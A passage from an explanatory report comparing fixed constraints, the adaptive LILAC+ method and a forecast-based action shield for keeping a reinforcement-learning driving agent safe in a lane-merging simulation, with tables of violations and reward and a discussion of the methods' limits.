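| Fixed constraints | 4.76 ± 0.09 | 119.48 ± 2.74 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 109.70 ± 1.21 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97% of violations, so most of the improvement came from having constraints at all. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but earned 8% less reward than the fixed constraints did. Tomashevskiy calls its reward competitive, which is fair compared with fixed constraints, but it is 38% below the unconstrained agent's. LILAC+ also kept slightly less clearance from other vehicles than the fixed constraints did, so it did not reduce violations simply by always staying further away.

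These results depend on accurate information about the traffic. In the experiment, LILAC+ read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer from a few seconds of movement whether nearby drivers were aggressive, and a mistake could loosen the limits when they should tighten. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the safety argument fails if the context is wrong, if traffic changes in a way the predictor has never seen, or if no safe action or fallback exists.

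The July study, which used a simpler version of this idea in the same merging task, gives some evidence about what the shield contributes. Tomashevskiy used the forecast to change the reward, to shield actions, or to do both:

| Method | Violations in the first 1,000 steps after a change | Violations 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Changed reward | 5.6% | 6.0% |
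| Shield | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% |

The shield alone cut later violations by more than half, while changing the reward had a much smaller effect. The differences between using the shield alone and combining it with the reward change are close to the margin of error. Violations continued even with the shield, which relies on an estimate of each action's risk. The study doesn't report the agents' reward, so we don't know whether the extra safety reduced it.

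Neither study tested for forgetting. A developer could measure it as the rise in violations in light traffic after further training in heavy traffic, with the safety layer switched off.
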